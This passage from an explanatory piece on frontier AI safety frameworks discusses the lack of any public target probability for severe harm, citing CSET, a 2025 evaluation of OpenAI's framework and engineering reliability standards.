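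### No public target

Partial factors should be derived from a target probability, but no public body has set an accepted probability of severe harm from a frontier model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that in the EU, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must still define their criteria in advance, which makes the criteria harder to relax just before a release.

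*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave version 2 of OpenAI's framework a score of only 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It gave partial credit for defining severe harm but found no explicit link between that definition and OpenAI's capability thresholds. A limit on risk would also need a probability and a period of time, because "thousands of deaths" describes the harm OpenAI wants to prevent but not how small the chance of it should be.

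Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, argues that most fields demand very high probabilities of safety even though their stakes are much lower than human extinction. The paper's examples include the reliability targets in the US structural standard ASCE 7-22.

Engineers built safely before their codes had formal reliability targets, so developers can use separate factors without such a target. A developer can make its decisions more consistent by choosing its own target, but it cannot decide for everyone else how much risk they should accept.
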